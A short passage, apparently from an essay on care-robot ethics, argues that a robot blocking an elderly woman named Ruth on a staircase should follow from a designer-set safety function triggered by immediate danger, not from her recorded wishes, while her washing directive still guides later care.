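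The staircase example also gives little support to acting on earlier wishes. The reason to hold Ruth back is that she may be about to fall, and it would be just as strong if she had recorded no earlier wishes. If a designer allows the robot to block her path at all, this should be one of its fixed safety functions, triggered by the danger in front of her and not by her preference profile. Her directive about washing can still be a reason for the robot to come back after lunch with a warm flannel.
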